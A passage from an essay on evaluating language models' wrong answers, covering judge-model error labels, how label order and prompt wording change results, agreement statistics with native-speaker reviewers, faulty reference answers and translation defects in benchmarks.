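Only a slip in stating the answer fits the label's strict definition. To check for one, a researcher can give the model its own steps, with every statement of the final answer removed, and ask it to complete them several times. If every completion gives the correct answer, "Yoko Ono", the steps were clear enough and the original answer was a slip.

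Some wrong answers come from misreading the question. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that stronger models usually apply the physics correctly but may still calculate wrongly, substitute a familiar textbook result, or give a different quantity from the one requested. On the Imagine question, a model makes the last of these mistakes if it correctly works out the marriage but then gives its year. Asking the model to restate what it was asked for would help to identify the problem. However, strong models make few such errors to study. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%, which is consistent with one wrong answer in 75.

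Reading the full response next to the recorded answer reveals an extraction fault. The Novel Operator Test reports one in its early results. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR chains at depth 5 but 44% on ZENT chains. The unfamiliar name had led to longer responses, and the limit cut many of them off before the answer. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought the ZENT score to 100%.

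Scoring rules can have an equally large effect, as when exact matching rejects "NBC". For seven-billion-parameter models, Garcia reports a strict rate of 30% and a corrected rate of 100% for following the wrong line. The physics results contain a similar difference. A column headed "Symbolic" lists only 72.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is again consistent with a total of 75 questions. If this column shows a program's comparison of formulas, the program rejected about 20 answers that the main grading accepted.

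A missed faulty step is harder to find because the steps, the stated answer and the recorded answer all agree. Finding it requires checking each step against a source independent of the judge, such as the reference chain or a calculation by program. The judge's criteria also matter. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* used a judge model to score reasoning traces for visual puzzles, and found a mismatch between trace and answer in 38% of 480 evaluations. This figure combines right answers from flawed reasoning with wrong answers despite sound understanding. The judge scored whether the model had understood the concept, so a trace with the right idea but a mistake in applying it could count as sound.

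When slips after correct steps are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong in most of the cases it labels "correct reasoning, wrong answer". Suppose 510 wrong answers include 10 such slips and 500 errors with a faulty step. If the judge labels all 10 slips correctly but misses the faulty step in 10% of the other traces, it will apply the label to 60 answers, and 50 of those labels will be wrong. Researchers can estimate this miss rate by planting known errors in correct traces and counting how many the judge overlooks.

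The steps, the stated answer and the recorded answer also agree when the reference answer is wrong, but in that case all three are correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports on an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which had flaws such as incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. These flaws made the models look substantially worse than they were.

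Faulty reference answers cause a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and the scoring program rejects every answer a model gives to those 20 questions. A model that is actually right 60% of the time will have 412 answers marked wrong, about 12 of which are correct. A model that is right 99% of the time will have about 30 marked wrong, about 20 of which are correct. Faulty references therefore cause about 3% of the weaker model's apparent errors and about two-thirds of the stronger model's.

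An expert can check a reference by answering the question without seeing the reference or the model's answer. For the Imagine question, the expert would look up the performer and his marriages. The expert also has to decide whether the question has a single answer. For two of the audited benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts repaired questions where possible, but only by correcting the reference or adding an assumption needed to make the answer unique.

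The expert needs to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, as well as the answers marked wrong. A wrong answer can be marked right because the reference contains the same mistake. A review of only the answers marked wrong would miss these cases and could only raise a model's score.

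## Judges that agree on the answer but not on the error

An expert can check a reference answer by looking up the facts, but usually can't look up why a model went wrong. Error labels therefore depend on a reader's judgement, and the reader is often a judge model. In November 2026, Beesetty tested whether other readers would assign the same labels as a judge model, using 2,316 graded answers from twelve models in eleven languages.

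The questions are school mathematics, so the percentages and kappas can't be used to predict results on questions like the Imagine one. The causes behind them still apply, because none depends on arithmetic. When a scheme allows only one label per error, a judge has to choose whenever two labels fit. Judge models follow the wording of their instructions whatever the subject, and factual questions can lose a word in translation too. Judging the answer is easier in mathematics, though, because a grader only has to compare two numbers.

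### One judge and four labels

The 22 problems come from mGSM-Symbolic, a translated set of word problems, and are variations on only eight problems. Each model solved each problem in a separate call, without tools. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model and one of the twelve, then graded each output using the question and the reference answer. It reported the model's final answer, whether that answer was right, and, for each of three kinds of error, either a quotation from the output as evidence or the word "none". A fourth label covers errors without such evidence.

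| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | The model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops it or misapplies it as a whole |
| Reasoning Drift | The early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that carries through to the end |
| Format Instability | The output breaks a required structure (one group of problems only) |
| Mismodeling | The judge found no evidence for the other three labels |

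Despite its name, Compositional Collapse isn't the failure to combine known facts that *Composition Collapse* measures.

The best model answered 70% of the questions correctly and the weakest under 1%. Together, the twelve models gave 1,546 wrong answers. One output could contain evidence for several labels, but Beesetty wanted one label per error, so a program checked for Collapse first and moved on to the next label only if it found no evidence. Counted this way, Collapse was the most common error for every model.

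### How the order of the labels decides the result

An invented problem shows the effect of the order. A bakery has 40 rolls, of which six are burnt and can't be sold. It sells half of the rest. How many good rolls are left? The right answer is 17, and the table lists five ways to get it wrong.

| Error | Collapse evidence | Drift evidence | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
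|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the burnt rolls, then halves 40 and answers 20 | Yes | Yes | Collapse | Drift |
| Finds 34 good rolls, halves them, then subtracts the six burnt ones again and answers 11 | Yes | Yes | Collapse | Drift |
| Adds the burnt rolls to the 40 in the first step and answers 23 | Yes | No | Collapse | Collapse |
| Finds 34 good rolls, halves them wrongly and answers 16 | No | Yes | Drift | Drift |
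| Never mentions the burnt rolls and answers 20 | No | No | Mismodeling | Mismodeling |

The program labels three of the five errors as Collapse if it checks for Collapse first, and one as Collapse if it checks for Drift first. The outputs and the judge's evidence are the same in both cases.

In the real data, 775 of the 1,546 errors (50.1%) had evidence for more than one label, and in 761 of these the labels were Collapse and Drift. The definitions make this overlap likely, because noticing a necessary part of the problem is usually a correct early step and dropping it is a later error.

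Mismodeling applies only to errors that fit no other label, so its position makes no difference, and the other three labels can be put in six orders. Across these orders, Collapse's share of all errors ranges from 26.4% to 76.4%. Collapse is the most common error in three of them and Drift in the other three. When Beesetty swapped the order of these two labels, the most common error changed for eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was grading its own outputs. Only 10.9% of its errors had evidence for more than one label, compared with at least 30% for every other model. Its errors may be more distinct, or it may judge its own work differently.

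The order also changes which model appears to drop parts of a problem most often, even though the verdicts are the same. With Collapse first, Neural-Chat-7b has the highest share of Collapse errors, 90.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 has the second lowest, 62.5%. With Drift first, subtracting the overlap reduces Neural-Chat's share to about 18%, the second lowest, and Claude's to 51.6%, the highest.

Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse is the dominant error. He instead reports the share of each model's errors with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order. This share ranges from 50.0% to 90.2%, but it still relies on the judge recognising Collapse correctly.

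The fixed order of categories in *LLMEval-Fair* raises the same problem for factual exam questions, although people classified those errors. The first two categories, gaps in disciplinary knowledge and misunderstanding, account for 47.7% and 39.8% of the errors, and the other three make up the remaining 12.5%. *LLMEval-Fair* concludes that knowledge and comprehension are the main limits of current models. That may be true, but the order favours those two categories, and a reader can't work out by how much without knowing how many errors fit more than one category.

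### Comparing the judge with native speakers

To check the judge, Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages review 179 outputs, one reviewer per language. They marked whether each final answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They didn't see the name of the label or the judge's verdict.

The reviewers and the judge agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.932. All four disagreements involved text that had been cut off, either in the reviewer's copy or in the model's output. The reviewers marked 142 answers as wrong, and their error labels for these can be compared with the judge's.

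| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: Collapse** | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| **Judge: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| **Total** | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agree on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so the observed agreement is 72/142 = 0.5070. The judge chose Collapse for 94 answers and the reviewers for 52. If their choices were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

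(94/142 × 52/142) + (48/142 × 90/142) = 0.4567

and kappa is therefore

κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

This is barely better than chance. Two statistics designed to allow for uneven label counts are even lower, at 0.014 and 0.015, so the uneven counts don't explain the result.

A second judge model would not have been a good substitute for the human reviewers, because two models given the same prompt can interpret a label similarly to each other but differently from people. On the Collapse label, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a kappa of 0.348 with Claude, which had the same prompt, but at most 0.090 with the reviewers.

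The gap between 0.932 and 0.093 would probably be smaller on factual questions, partly because graders agree less about the answers. On the riddles, for example, native speakers reached 0.80.

### The effect of the judge's instructions

The low agreement has at least three possible explanations. The category may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, Claude Sonnet 5 may be bad at recognising it, or the prompt may have led Claude to apply it differently from the reviewers.

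Beesetty first had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. These reviewers answered "Unclear" for 21, which leaves 121 to compare. He then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions, word for word, in place of the original prompt. Claude answered "Unclear" for 15 of the 121, which leaves 106.

| Comparison on the Collapse label | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
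| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First reviewers and Claude, original prompt | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second reviewers and Claude, original prompt | 121 | 0.094 |
| First reviewers and Claude, reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second reviewers and Claude, reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Claude with each of the two prompts | 106 | 0.197 |

If the category were too vague, the two groups of reviewers would not have agreed at 0.659. If Claude were unable to recognise Collapse, new instructions would not have brought it to 0.636. The option to answer "Unclear" doesn't explain the improvement either, because on the same 106 answers Claude's original labels reach only 0.147 with the second reviewers. The prompt is the best remaining explanation. It differed from the reviewers' instructions in four ways:

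- It defined Collapse to include parts of the problem that the model had invented, as well as those it had noticed.
- It told Claude to look for every kind of error in every output. The reviewers answered a single question, and the first group answered it only for answers they had marked as wrong.
- It gave no example, while the reviewers saw one.
- It told Claude to judge the output against the reference answer.

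Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Restoring them one at a time would take only four more runs over 142 outputs. Both groups of reviewers also saw the same example, and they may have agreed partly because it gave them the same narrow idea of Collapse. The results show that people and Claude can apply this definition in the same way, but they don't show whether the definition is right.

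Giving a judge model the human guidelines doesn't guarantee agreement either. Yadav and colleagues' judge model had them and still assigned a different category to about a quarter of the traces.

The material a judge sees can affect its scores, as can its instructions. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 245 Korean policy reports to answer questions, and many of its test questions take several hops. A judge model graded the same 100 answers twice, once with the record of the system's fact-checking step and once without. Five answers received different scores, and all five scored higher with the record. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the record raises a judge's scores.

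### A missing clause that looked like a reasoning failure

With the original prompt, Claude put 66.2% of the reviewed errors under Collapse, while the first reviewers put 36.6% there. Beesetty split the comparison by language and found that Telugu, Swahili and Bengali accounted for nearly all of the difference, so it may not show that judge models overuse the label in general. The Telugu and Bengali outputs all came from one group of two problems, so he read those problems in each language.

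In the English version of one of the two problems, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The reference answer is 89%, because 801 of the 900 animals have spots, including all 702 of Ibrahim's puppies. The Bengali and Chinese translations have only "13 puppies", which makes the right answer 99 out of 900, or 11%. The Bengali outputs typically give this answer. Every model, including three that were right more than 67% of the time overall, failed to give the reference answer to either problem in these two languages.

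Claude had the reference answer, which is correct only if the puppies have spots. It therefore looked for the step where the model dropped the spots, and it labelled 27 of the 32 reviewed Bengali and Chinese outputs as Collapse. The first reviewers gave that label to four of the outputs, and the second reviewers to eight. One of the second reviewers, who hadn't been asked about the translation, noted that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots.

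The defect affects 46 outputs, about 3% of all the errors but 23% of those the reviewers labelled. Without the two problems, Claude put 56.5% of the errors under Collapse and the reviewers put 48.2% there, so most of the apparent bias disappears, but kappa rises only to 0.180. The missing clause explains much of why Claude used the label more often than the reviewers, but little of their disagreement about individual errors.

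Beesetty had already run a simple check on the translations by comparing the numbers in each version of a problem. It caught a Chinese problem in which eight vacant apartments in each of five buildings had become "every apartment", which changes the answer from 40 to 500. It could not detect the missing spots because all the numbers were still there.

The check would find even less on factual questions, which may have no numbers to compare. Suppose the question is "Who was the first spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the reference answer is "Cynthia Powell", and a translator leaves out "first". Most models would reply "Yoko Ono". A judge that trusts the reference might label this a wrong entity or an unmet condition, and if many models gave the same answer, they would seem to be weak in that language. A bilingual reader who compares the two versions of the question would notice the missing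 word.

### Agreement label by label

An overall agreement figure can hide labels on which raters hardly agree. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (July 2026), Oladri, Priya and Wu studied quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits. A judge model sorted 30,000 outputs into six categories, two for right answers and four for wrong ones. Two people labelled 300 of the outputs and reached a kappa of 0.906. On a separate sample of 600, two judge models chose the same category 71.3% of the time.

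| Category | Two people (kappa) | Two judge models (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| No Failure | 0.852 | 90.3% |
| Hollow Convergence: right answer, incomplete reasoning | 0.723 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut Collapse: necessary steps skipped | 1.000 | 80.6% |
| Premise Hijacking: sound reasoning from a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% |
| Overcounting: unnecessary steps after the right result | 1.000 | 7.7% |
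| Confidence Snowballing: one early error carried through | 1.000 | 0.0% |

The judges agreed on about 88% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, based on the number of outputs in each category. The kappa of 0.906 measures agreement between two people, so it can't show that the judge model applied the labels as people would.

The definitions of Premise Hijacking and Confidence Snowballing are also hard to tell apart. If a model writes that Paul McCartney performed Imagine and then correctly names McCartney's wife, it has reasoned soundly from a false assumption and also carried an early error through to the end, so both labels fit. The two annotators nevertheless agreed perfectly on both labels, so they may have shared a rule that the definitions don't state.

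One of the main findings depends on the least reliable label. After the strongest quantization, Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8% to almost none of the smallest model's wrong answers, while Shortcut Collapse rose from 44% to 78%. The same judge labelled the outputs before and after, so something about them probably changed. But the judge models agreed on none of the 36 cases of Confidence Snowballing, so it is doubtful that the change was a drop in that particular error. Oladri and colleagues mark this label and Overcounting as less certain.

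Agreement is much higher when the labels are easy to tell apart at a glance. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) switched off small parts of a model and used a judge model to classify the resulting failures. One category was for incoherent text, one for fluent text with missing or wrong information, and one for everything else. One of the researchers labelled 50 failures without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 39 (kappa of 0.633). They matched on 37 of the 40 failures that both had put in one of the first two categories (kappa of 0.851), and on two of the six that the judge had labelled "Other".

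A label can have high agreement and still be uninformative, because it can mix errors with different remedies. The judge's instructions, for example, describe the category for fluent text as a failure of retrieval, and illustrate it with a model that solves an equation correctly, gets −9, and then fails to identify −9 as option B. This error follows correct reasoning and has little in common with an error caused by never having learned a fact.

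Khoeurn and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that searches once and then answers. The two systems' average scores differed on 38 factual questions. A person, helped by a language model, identified the lower-scoring system's main error on each question. The person knew which system had produced each answer. GPT-5 then repeated the task without the systems' names and with the two answers in random order.

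GPT-5 identified the same losing system as the original rater for all 38 questions, but this was easy because it could see the scores. It chose the same main error for 26 of them (68%, kappa of 0.63). In GPT-5's labels, "wrong region or indicator" rose from six cases to 13, and "missing hop" fell from three to none because GPT-5 called all three incomplete answers. Someone who saw only GPT-5's table would conclude that these systems never miss a hop. Other labels were more stable. Both raters found that only the simpler system lost by refusing to answer, in six cases by one count and seven by the other.

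Agreement was higher when the task was closer to looking something up. The researchers split 20 of the system's answers into 195 claims and checked where the support for each came from, if it had any. GPT-5 agreed with the original coder on 91% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.86.

### Taxonomies that models build

In all of these cases, people chose the labels before the sorting began. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, have a model derive the labels from the errors. ErrorMap is the procedure, and ErrorAtlas is the list of 17 categories that it produced from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. It works as follows:

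1. A judge model reads the question, the wrong answer, the reference if there is one, and correct answers from other models if available. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against the list.
2. It identifies the first major error and describes it in a short phrase of its own.
3. A model groups these phrases into categories, a batch at a time, and revises the categories after each batch.
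4. A model assigns every error to one of the finished categories.

When a trace has errors in two different places, choosing the first major error decides which one to label without ranking the labels. This doesn't help when two labels fit the same error. If a trace begins with "Paul McCartney performed Imagine", that statement is both a "Factual Error", which covers inaccurate information, and an "Incorrect Identification", which covers misidentified entities. Only the "Factual Error" label would suggest a gap in knowledge.

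Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories cover 95.2% of the errors, but high coverage is easy to achieve with categories as broad as "Logical Reasoning Error".

They also report an accuracy of 92%, which they measured by showing another judge model an error with two labels, the assigned one and one drawn at random from the rest, and asking which fitted better. Guessing would score 50%. The test is easy because a random alternative is usually absurd, as "Unit Conversion Error" would be for the McCartney statement. Suppose that half of all errors fit a second label exactly as well as the assigned one, and that each of the 16 other labels is equally likely to be the alternative. The equally good label would then appear in one out of 32 cases, and the judge would choose it in half of those. If the judge made no other mistakes, it would still score over 98%, although half of the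 labels were arbitrary. A harder test would offer the most similar label as the alternative.

In another comparison, ErrorMap's categories for GPT-4o's errors on a set of exam questions had roughly the same shares as in an earlier manual analysis. But two sets of labels can have similar shares and still differ on individual errors. In an early sample of six languages, Beesetty's judge put 62.1% of the errors under Collapse and the reviewers put 58.6% there, yet their kappa was only 0.280.

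In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked their automatically built taxonomy more thoroughly. It covers 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discussed a question before answering. Some of the questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A debate can have any number of labels, so the labels don't need to be ranked to choose one.

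Three annotators each read the same 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before they saw the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched one of its detailed labels. This is better evidence of coverage than ErrorMap's figure, because the annotators could have named errors that the taxonomy lacked. They then saw the labels and chose all that applied. Their overlap, the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number that at least one of them used, was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones. The automatic labels matched the final human labels with F1 scores of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. None of these figures corrects for chance, and they may make the labels look more reliable than they are, since one broad category applied to 94.9% of the failed debates.

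Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended in the right answer, using a prompt that hid the outcome, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so labelling one in a wrong answer may be accurate without explaining why the answer was wrong. "Persistent wrong framing", in which the group keeps working from a mistaken view of the question, is a more promising explanation, since it appeared in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Most error tables include only wrong answers, so they can't show this difference.

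### Four checks and their cost

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares error rates between models.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change the order of the labels and see whether the most common error changes | One pass over the stored verdicts |
| Report how many errors fit more than one label | Nothing |
| Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases | 179 outputs in the first round and 142 in the second |
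| If the judge uses a label much more often than people do, find the questions responsible | One split of the agreement table |

The checks on order and overlap are this easy only if the judge has recorded its evidence for each label separately. If it recorded only one label per error, as the annotators of *LLMEval-Fair* did, someone would have to reread the outputs.

Human labelling takes the most work. A MuSiQue trace could take Yadav and colleagues' annotators four minutes, and at that rate the two rounds would require about 21 hours of reading. The sample also has to include difficult material. The early sample of six languages showed almost no excess of Collapse labels, because the reviewers who finished first had the languages in which the models did best.

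With only one round of reviewers, Beesetty would have concluded that the category was at fault. Adding the second reviewers required 142 more labels, but it made it possible to distinguish a bad category from a bad prompt. Researchers who can collect only 140 labels could have two people read the same 70 outputs. The estimate of kappa would be less precise, but it would still reveal a gap as large as the one between 0.659 and 0.094.
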